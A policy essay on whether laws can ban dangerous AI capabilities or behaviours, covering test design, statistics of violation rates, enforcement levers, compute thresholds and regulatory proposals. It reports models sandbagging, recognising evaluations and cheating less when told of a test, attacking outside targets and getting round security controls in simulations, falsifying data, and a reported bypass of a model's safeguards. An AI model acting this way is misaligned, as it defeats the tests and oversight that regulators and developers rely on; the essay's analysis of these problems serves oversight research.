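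Refusals can also hide a capability, so developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version with less safety training. Anthropic used one to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A more thorough test trains the model further on the dangerous task itself, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, but this costs more and takes expertise.

More computing power at run time lets a model reason for longer or try again. A model that succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts would probably fail a test that allowed only one, but 50 independent attempts would give it a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Anthropic had to correct its report on Claude Fable 5 because the model had done best on one test at the "high" effort setting rather than the maximum. Testers therefore need to try several settings.

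A capability ban therefore needs a limit on testers' effort, as the EU's image ban has. Legislators could, for example, cap expert hours and further training, and treat a model as legal if testers can't bring out the banned capability within those limits. The limits should roughly match a real attacker's resources, which for an open-weight model include the means to retrain it. Casper and Mindermann want test reports to record the model's version, its tools and the methods testers used to bring out its abilities. Without those details, a second laboratory couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the model's lack of ability or to inadequate testing.

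### Models that hold back or recognise the test

A model can also score badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have observed it in experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when testers instruct Astra to underperform, it can do so without the company's monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it tends to. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1, although monitors could miss a skilful case.

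Testers can look for other evidence that a low score is genuine. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks it used on GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The checks work only if the reasoning is informative and the company answers honestly. OpenAI has since found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, so reviewing it is becoming a weaker check.

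A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Li and colleagues studied 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

A model that can recognise a test may not usually think about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports how often Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested. OpenAI's system card includes figures from Apollo Research, which examined the models' reasoning in its own tests. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results for recent Claude models.

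| Model | What testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mentions of being tested, in one alignment test | About 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mentions of being tested, in Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions of being tested, in Apollo's tests at the same effort setting | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions of being tested, in Apollo's tests at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 35% |
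| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% |

The companies used different tests and methods, so figures are best compared only within a company. At both companies, the newer model recognised tests more often.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

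The newest models may cheat less when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result is tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If it holds more widely, an inspector who announced a test could measure a cheating rate about a fifth of the real one.

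Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if real people could get hurt. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but AISI could not establish how far this explained its behaviour.

### What a clean result proves

For a propensity, testers have to estimate a rate, and finding no violations does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without any violation is:

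(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a violation, testers can be 95 percent confident that the model's violation rate is below 0.1 percent. At that rate, it would still commit 100,000 violations in 100 million uses. If a law allowed one violation per million uses, testers would need 3 million trials without one to reach the same confidence. A single violation in those trials would raise the upper bound on the rate from about 1 to about 1.6 per million, and the model would fail.

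In its largest test of Astra, for example, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new ending while another model imitated the tools. Monitors gave 34 endings the second-highest severity rating, for behaviour such as getting round security controls. That is 0.063 percent, or about 63,000 cases in 100 million tasks. No ending received the highest rating, for behaviour that formed part of a broader misaligned plan. By the formula, the rate of such behaviour could still be as high as 0.0055 percent, or about 5,500 cases in 100 million. Both calculations assume that the monitors missed nothing.

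The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true in real tests. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the testers have observed only 100 independent cases. The upper bound is then 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

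Usually the runs are only partly alike. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 runs per scenario, even a correlation of 0.2 makes 3,000 trials equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to nearly 0.7 percent. Writing more scenarios would lower the bound much more than repeating the old ones.

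The scenarios also have to resemble real use. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where the internet seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Changing the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent).

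Neither figure is the model's true propensity, because the rate depends on the mix of instructions and tasks. A law that limited a propensity would have to specify that mix. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, is a promising way to construct the mix, but OpenAI's tasks came from its own engineers, whose work differs from what the public does with the model.

If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, more trials of the same kind can't show how it would behave outside tests. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Taken alone, the second result would put the upper bound on the falsification rate at 0.015 percent. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because the model so often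 recognised the tests.

### Whether the test measures the trait in the law

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It matters for a ban because a court has to decide whether a model has the trait named in the law, and a laboratory can only report the model's test score.

Many benchmarks poorly measure what they are meant to test. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut. They also describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks.

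Whether a test is good evidence depends on how the ban defines the trait, as the case of biological weapons shows. Casper and Mindermann report that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts on a written test of how well they help with virology laboratory protocols. But in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. The written test would be good evidence under a ban on "expert-level virology knowledge", but under a ban on "meaningful uplift" it would show only that uplift was possible.

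*EvalDetectBench*, which tests how well models recognise evaluations, provides a subtler example. Li and colleagues found that about 11 percent of the variation in their scores depended on which model had written the transcripts. Every model they tested rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of other companies' models. Without a correction, the test partly measured writing style, which could change how the models ranked. A developer whose model narrowly failed a legal limit would look for this kind of flaw.

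*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes benchmarks as most useful for showing that a capability exists. Benchmarks don't measure how likely anyone is to use the capability or how much harm would follow, which also depends on attackers and their targets. Participants in the paper's workshop wanted tests built around specific scenarios, such as the simulated computer networks that AISI uses.

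Lewis (2026) objects more generally in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra point represents an equal gain in AI capability, as each degree Celsius represents an equal rise in temperature. Legislators could still require a new model to score no higher than an older one on the same test, but a rule that a model may be "no more than 20 percent more capable" would have no clear meaning.

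### Tests that become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is more capable. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for its predecessor. This score shows that Astra can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do.

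Some of these flaws were public before OpenAI trained Astra, and the model might have learned the answers, so OpenAI built a new version of the test around flaws from June to August 2026. It has also retired some tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum.

When every new model scores near the top of a capability test, the test can still show that a model is over a limit, but it can't separate dangerous models from acceptable ones, which a law would usually need it to do. The regulator then has to find a harder test or ban all the new models. Legislators would do better to let an agency choose and replace the tests than to name a benchmark in a statute.

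A near-perfect safety score has a different weakness, which is that the test may be outdated. In one test, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attempts to override its higher-priority instructions. Astra may be very secure, or attackers may have found better methods since the test was designed.

### Different testers, different verdicts

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in systems they had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol went for the shortcut 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. But Astra attacked outside targets in 12 percent of runs in an AISI simulation that put it under similar pressure. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour and declined to draw a conclusion from them.

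These findings are compatible because OpenAI compared two models on the same tasks, while AISI wanted to know whether Astra would ever do something it shouldn't in a new setting. OpenAI also acknowledged that the absence of attacks on two planted targets was limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere. But a court applying a ban would need a single answer, and either side could choose the evaluator whose findings helped its case.

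Attempts to find a model's worst behaviour are especially hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues note that the results depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model has. Some researchers doubt that the method can give reliable results. For a capability, a regulator could reasonably accept the worst finding from any competent team, since one confirmed success shows that the model has the capability. For a propensity, testers would have to agree on a protocol in advance, because an average over different tests has little meaning.

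### Days to test, weeks between releases

Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo cited the short period as another reason not to treat the low rates as strong evidence. It also had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's instead.

Releases are now only weeks apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 seven weeks after that. Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, not counting the time to recruit volunteers and analyse the results. Requiring a trial like this for every model would delay each release by months. Without that requirement, a regulator might rely on evidence about a model that the company had already replaced.

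One compromise is to test one model thoroughly and then check later versions for differences. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 5.5. It found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical tests, and the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older one below the higher weapons threshold. Checking for differences saves time, but several modest improvements can add up to a large one, so the regulator would need to compare each new model with the last one that was fully assessed rather than its immediate predecessor.

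### What two international reviews found missing

The two most authoritative recent reviews describe the science of testing AI as immature. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026 with advice from representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform before release and how they behave afterwards. AI developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards. Testers who find no problem have not shown that the risk is low, especially if they had little access or time. There is no established procedure for checking a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

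In July, Casper and Mindermann published a list of research needs, including several that a capability ban would depend on: more reliable ways to bring out specific harmful capabilities, methods for inferring the existence of rare or suppressed ones, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

They also recommend secure facilities where outside testers could examine a model without seeing its parameters and the developer could not see which tests they ran. This would protect trade secrets and make it harder to train a model just to pass the tests. Researchers already know such facilities are possible, but developers and testers still have to build them and agree on how much access each test requires.

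### What human trials and interpretability add

Uplift trials partly solve the problem of construct validity because they measure whether people succeed, which is usually what a weapons rule is about. They are slow, and they need many participants when few people succeed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in success from 7 to 14 percent, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times Active Site's total. The tasks also have to be harmless, so researchers must argue that success at them predicts success with a real weapon.

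Comparison groups will become harder to find. To measure uplift, researchers need to know how well people would do without advanced AI, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* predicts that historical data on unaided attackers will become scarce as AI spreads into ordinary work. Trials with recruited volunteers may then be the only way to measure it. These trials are best suited to checking every year or two whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

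Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, which can reveal information that does not appear in its written output. Anthropic found in June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests but did not always put it into words, so a tester who read only their reasoning would have underestimated that awareness.

Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. After they adjusted its internal activity, the model behaved during the test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on leading models, it would address the main weakness of propensity tests.

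Interpretability currently makes it easier to suspect a trait than to confirm it or rule it out. Bengio and colleagues warn that current techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing how often awareness of being tested affects Mythos 5.2's choices without estimating how much its behaviour changes, or whether it becomes better or worse. Developers have the access needed to make that estimate, so a regulator could require them to publish it.

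### A fair comparison with biology

Biology regulators also lack such tests for most of the traits they worry about. CDC uses expert judgement to choose select agents, and reviewers use it to assess gain-of-function research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the framework for research open to misuse the most technically mature attempt to apply thresholds to capabilities that could enable mass harm, but reviewers still have to use judgement to apply it.

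Anthropic also used judgement when it decided that Opus 5.5 fell below the higher weapons threshold. It based this decision on weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts, and no single score was decisive. Rejecting AI rules because they need this kind of judgement would be unfair, since biosafety rules have depended on it for decades.

AI testers have some advantages, since they can run a model thousands of times under identical conditions and keep an exact copy for another laboratory to check.

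But biologists know much more about the organisms being regulated than AI experts know about new models. Doctors have treated anthrax for generations, while an AI model may be only weeks old when a company releases it. An AI model may also change its behaviour because it is being tested, which a virus doesn't do. And federal officials decide which microbes are select agents, while AI companies usually judge their own models. Expert judgements about AI models would deserve more trust if the experts were independent and published their reasons.

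### Lines that present tests can support

| Kind of line | Can today's tests support it? |
|---|---|
| The model must not complete a stated dangerous task | Yes, to prove a breach; a failed attempt does not prove compliance |
| Testers must fail to get the result within a stated budget of time, tools and training | Yes, if the budget matches what real attackers can afford |
| The model must do no better than a named older model on the same test | Yes, until the test is saturated |
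| The model must misbehave less often than a stated rate on a stated mix of tasks | Partly; independent trials can support rates down to about 3/n, but test recognition can make the result misleading |
| The model must lack the capability, or never misbehave | No |

A legal limit that specifies a testing budget is probably the best option available for capabilities, because developers can know in advance what they have to show. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, so regulators would need the power to reopen a case when someone finds a better testing method.

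Legislators also have to decide what happens when test results are unclear. If a model were illegal whenever testers could not rule out a capability, a ban could cover most leading models. If it were illegal only after a test found the capability, developers would benefit from weak testing. As with a limit on loss, it is better for an unclear result to trigger a duty, such as adding stronger filters or restricting access, than a ban.

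## Enforcement, and the case for regulating whole systems

Test results don't restrain anyone unless a regulator can make the developer act on them. Biology regulators do this by controlling something researchers need, such as a sample or a grant. AI regulators have a harder job because they could most easily control things such as chips and large companies, from which they can learn little about whether a particular model has a banned trait.

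### What gives each regulator its power

| Rule | What the regulator controls | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Physical samples, backed by criminal law | Holders of unlisted organisms |
| US gain-of-function policy | Federal research money | Privately funded laboratories |
| Limits on chimeras | Research money in the US, licences in Britain, criminal law for a few mixtures | Privately funded laboratories in most American states |
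| EU ban on sexual images | Access to the European market | Anonymous operators abroad |

Regulators have the most control over physical materials such as anthrax, because a vial is in one place at a time and possessing it without registration is a crime.

Governments can enforce bans at universities by controlling research money, because universities depend heavily on federal grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Controlling access to a market works better for AI. The EU can fine a company with European customers or make it withdraw a product, though most of the leading nudify sites were still online when the ban began. Criminal law can apply to people who need neither a grant nor a licence, but it requires a clear definition of the offence, which is easy to write for a named microbe and very hard to write for "superintelligence".

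### What an AI regulator could control

A model's parameters are the closest equivalent to a pathogen sample, but people can copy them almost for free. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the size of the top open models as about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions as they go. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that every copy has been deleted.

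Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A regulator who monitors large data centres could therefore prevent a model's training much more easily than its use. Smuggled chips and secret military data centres would weaken this control. Barnett suggests that new chips should work only if they can prove their location.

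Cloud companies rent out chips, so they can check their customers and cut them off. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that data centres report how customers use them, and that governments approve large training runs in advance. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the customer is training.

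A government could also require developers to hold a licence, which would put the burden on them to show that they comply. Finally, it could have inspectors regularly interview the relatively few people who can advance the most capable AI. But researchers could move abroad, and interviews would reveal less as AI systems took over more of the research. Protecting employees who report violations would be less intrusive and probably more useful.

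### The order against Claude Fable 5

US export controls have already led Anthropic to suspend a whole model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round its safeguards that gave them access to its hacking skills. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, including Americans.

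The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, July 2026), but no tester could measure such alignment.

The order shows that a government can stop the supply of a model within days if the developer hosts it. It would not have affected copies of an open-weight model. It also fit the problem poorly, because the concern was a capability but the order restricted users by nationality and stopped harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

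### How a banned trait can return after approval

A regulator approves a model as it was when tested. Anyone can later fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals or teach it what its developer left out. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but those companies can monitor the work and stop it.

Tools can restore a capability without changing the model's parameters. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written when models were much weaker, cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that added software could give models dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking. It also warns that a model that keeps learning during use could change so much that its original test results no longer apply.

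Combinations of models are even harder to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a sophisticated agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test of whether it helps with weapons, but together they could be dangerous. Regulators couldn't test every combination, since 1,000 models make almost 500,000 pairs.

Responsibility should depend on who could reasonably have prevented the trait's return. A company that hosts a model should be responsible for what its fine-tuning service and tools make possible. The developer of an open-weight model should be responsible for changes that are cheap and foreseeable, such as removing refusals. A law could define these as changes that testers can make within a stated budget. Beyond that budget, whoever modified the model or connected it to other models should be responsible.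 This would encourage developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data instead of relying on refusals.

In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says courts should divide responsibility according to fault. Companies would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care, and complying with AI regulations would not protect them from lawsuits. That approach suits harms with several causes. But someone who modifies an AI system anonymously may be impossible to sue, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. Amodei accepts that liability isn't enough and wants regulation as well.

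### Developers abroad and models kept in-house

Governments have the least control over a foreign developer that gives its model away. They can forbid domestic companies to host or sell the model, which would keep it out of most commercial products, but people could still run it on their own computers.

Amodei would restrict China's access to chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He would also crack down on *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers. These measures might slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't make Chinese models safer.

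Barnett argues that rival states will accept lasting limits only if they can check one another's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. For AI, governments could start by checking satellite images, power use and supply-chain records, but they may refuse to let rivals into military data centres.

A rule on sales also misses models that companies keep for themselves, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another case, in which a developer uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets. A regulator can't test such a model by signing up as a customer, so it needs the right to enter the company and inspect its systems.

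### The case for regulating more than a trait

A ban that takes effect only when a model shows a dangerous trait may come too late, because nobody can prove that every copy of the model has been deleted. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, a government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing has to restrict something it can measure beforehand, such as the size of the training run.

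A trait ban can also discourage companies from investigating their own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous trait brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason to avoid looking for one or to keep quiet about what it finds. The public depends heavily on these companies for information about AI's dangers, so losing that information could be serious.

Other dangers don't come from a model's traits. A spy might steal an important training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety check. A regulator who examined only finished models would miss all of these.

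The argument for regulating something broader than a single capability is most convincing when one stolen or escaped copy of a model could be catastrophic. It is much weaker for sexual images, because a provider can add a filter before anyone uses the image model. If regulators do choose a broader target, the main candidates are training compute and the developer.

### Training-compute thresholds

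The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. A developer can estimate the figure for an ordinary language model before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold.

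CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and that it correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do. A high compute threshold also exempts smaller developers automatically, because they can't afford training runs that large.

The correlation weakens as training methods improve. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same ability, a model that took C operations at first will take this many after t years:

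C / g^t

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. Two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations if g is 3, or about 2.8 × 10^21 if g is 60. Both amounts are far below the EU's threshold.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to catch dangerous models that fall below it, but that would bring in older or less efficient models that are no more dangerous than before. Leaving the threshold alone also causes problems, because chips get cheaper and ordinary developers eventually cross it with models that may be harmless.

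Counting operations is also becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate training text with another model. A developer just over the threshold would argue for leaving them out.

Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on pretraining compute would weaken because progress through larger pretraining runs seemed to be ending. That judgment now looks premature, because METR found that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026. But if better methods account for much of that improvement, a compute threshold is still becoming less accurate.

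### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett examines what could prevent governments from halting AI development later, without arguing that they must halt it now. The plan he wants to keep possible would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Governments would track new chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient, and each country would verify that others were complying. People could keep using existing models.

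He identifies 15 developments that could make this plan unworkable and classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse. These are continued progress in training methods, new kinds of AI that need much less compute, and the creation or release of dangerous models, including ones that can survive without human help. Because nobody knows when it will be too late, he recommends that governments start tracking chips and building monitoring systems now.

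That advice is sensible even for people who oppose a halt, because the same systems could help enforce milder rules. But the full plan would be far more intrusive than most trait bans, because it would restrict what scientists may study.

It also rests on the doubtful assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, which is why Barnett would allow people to keep using them. But his definition of a dangerous model includes any that can substantially help develop one, and AI may already have made Anthropic's research nearly twice as fast. If today's models meet the definition, governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as training, which he says could be prohibitively difficult.

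### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in one part of a firm can make its other products risky. By contrast, a change in a drug manufacturer's procedures doesn't normally make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous.

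Regulating the company avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A covered company could be required to report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or using, and to report major changes as they happen. Regulators could also inspect its security and management. The proposal leaves open how strict these duties should be, from simple disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive.

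A company might split itself into several firms to stay below the spending limit. Courts already deal with that trick in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and it would be easy to notice among the five to ten leading American AI companies.

Small developers are a more serious gap. If dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, a small team could produce a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They recommend investing heavily in society's defences, and warn that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

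### Amodei's November proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but its proposed evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he now thinks companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely. He sets out five principles for legislation, and Stanton reports the details:

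- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new leading model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block releases, internal use and further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
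- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training is the largest change from June. It would let officials act before a finished model exists, which most trait bans don't allow. Evaluators inside the company would make that power more useful, because they could see warning signs during training that would never appear in a published report.

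Amodei had earlier considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures. A company could then move faster by making its models safer, which a limit on compute would not reward.

Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on stronger ones. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Neither step binds its competitors, and Amodei argues that the law must cover everyone because one careless company could endanger the public.

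### What broad rules cost

A rule based on size applies to harmless work as well as dangerous work, so a large developer might have to wait for approval to train a model that turns out to be no more dangerous than its last one. But the rule would affect few companies. Rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on developers because they affect many more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill under which a company might have had to write a risk assessment before advertising a job on social media.

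Critics also fear that regulation would entrench the leading companies. Amodei responded that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and help smaller ones, usually by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs (Fortune, August 2026). But a growing competitor would eventually lose its exemption and have to meet the same requirements as companies with far larger legal departments.

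Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting industry leaders police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is a good reason to have an independent agency write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei's proposed rules are wrong. Amodei also says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

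Broad rules could also give government too much power. Officials who can stop any training run might favour friendly companies or punish critics. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, but a procedure can't define what makes a risk "unacceptable". To do that, lawmakers have to name the traits the law is meant to guard against, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. A broad rule can postpone defining these traits only until officials have to decide whether to let a model proceed.

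### Size decides who, traits decide what

Several proposals use compute or company size to decide whom to test, then use traits to decide what happens next. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out one of the most detailed.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Traits that matter | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
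| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, if they earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Biological risk, hacking, loss of control, automated AI research | Block releases and impose fines tied to worldwide revenue |
| ARI, August 2026 | Developers of models of at least 10^26 operations that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Similar dangers, plus other weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation | Set minimum standards, inspect companies and halt training, internal use or release in an emergency |

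Under ARI's plan, each covered developer would state in advance which test results require it to add safeguards, notify the government or stop. Unlike California's current law, the plan would hold these commitments to federal minimum standards, so a company couldn't protect itself with vague promises. If examiners and a company disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would stop until they settled the dispute.

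Emergency orders would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court would need substantial evidence of current or imminent severe harm. The order against Fable lasted more than two weeks. ARI says the Trump administration was still regularly blocking releases in August "based on unspecified criteria", so a deadline and a standard of evidence would be improvements.

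A mixed design also reduces developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangerous traits, because a large developer is covered whatever it finds. Some incentive remains because a bad result still brings extra duties. ARI would therefore have government staff test the models themselves and check whether companies had done the tests they promised. Anthropic would start with independent evaluators hired by the developers, which would require less government expertise but might give evaluators a reason to please their clients.

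Neither plan would cover a small team that retrains a downloaded model to help with biological weapons. ARI wants regulators to eventually replace the compute threshold with a workable definition based on capabilities, but that would bring back all the difficulties of measuring capabilities. Legislators could instead keep the size threshold for routine supervision and add a separate offence of knowingly publishing a model that gives specified help with biological weapons. That offence would be a trait ban that applies to developers of any size.
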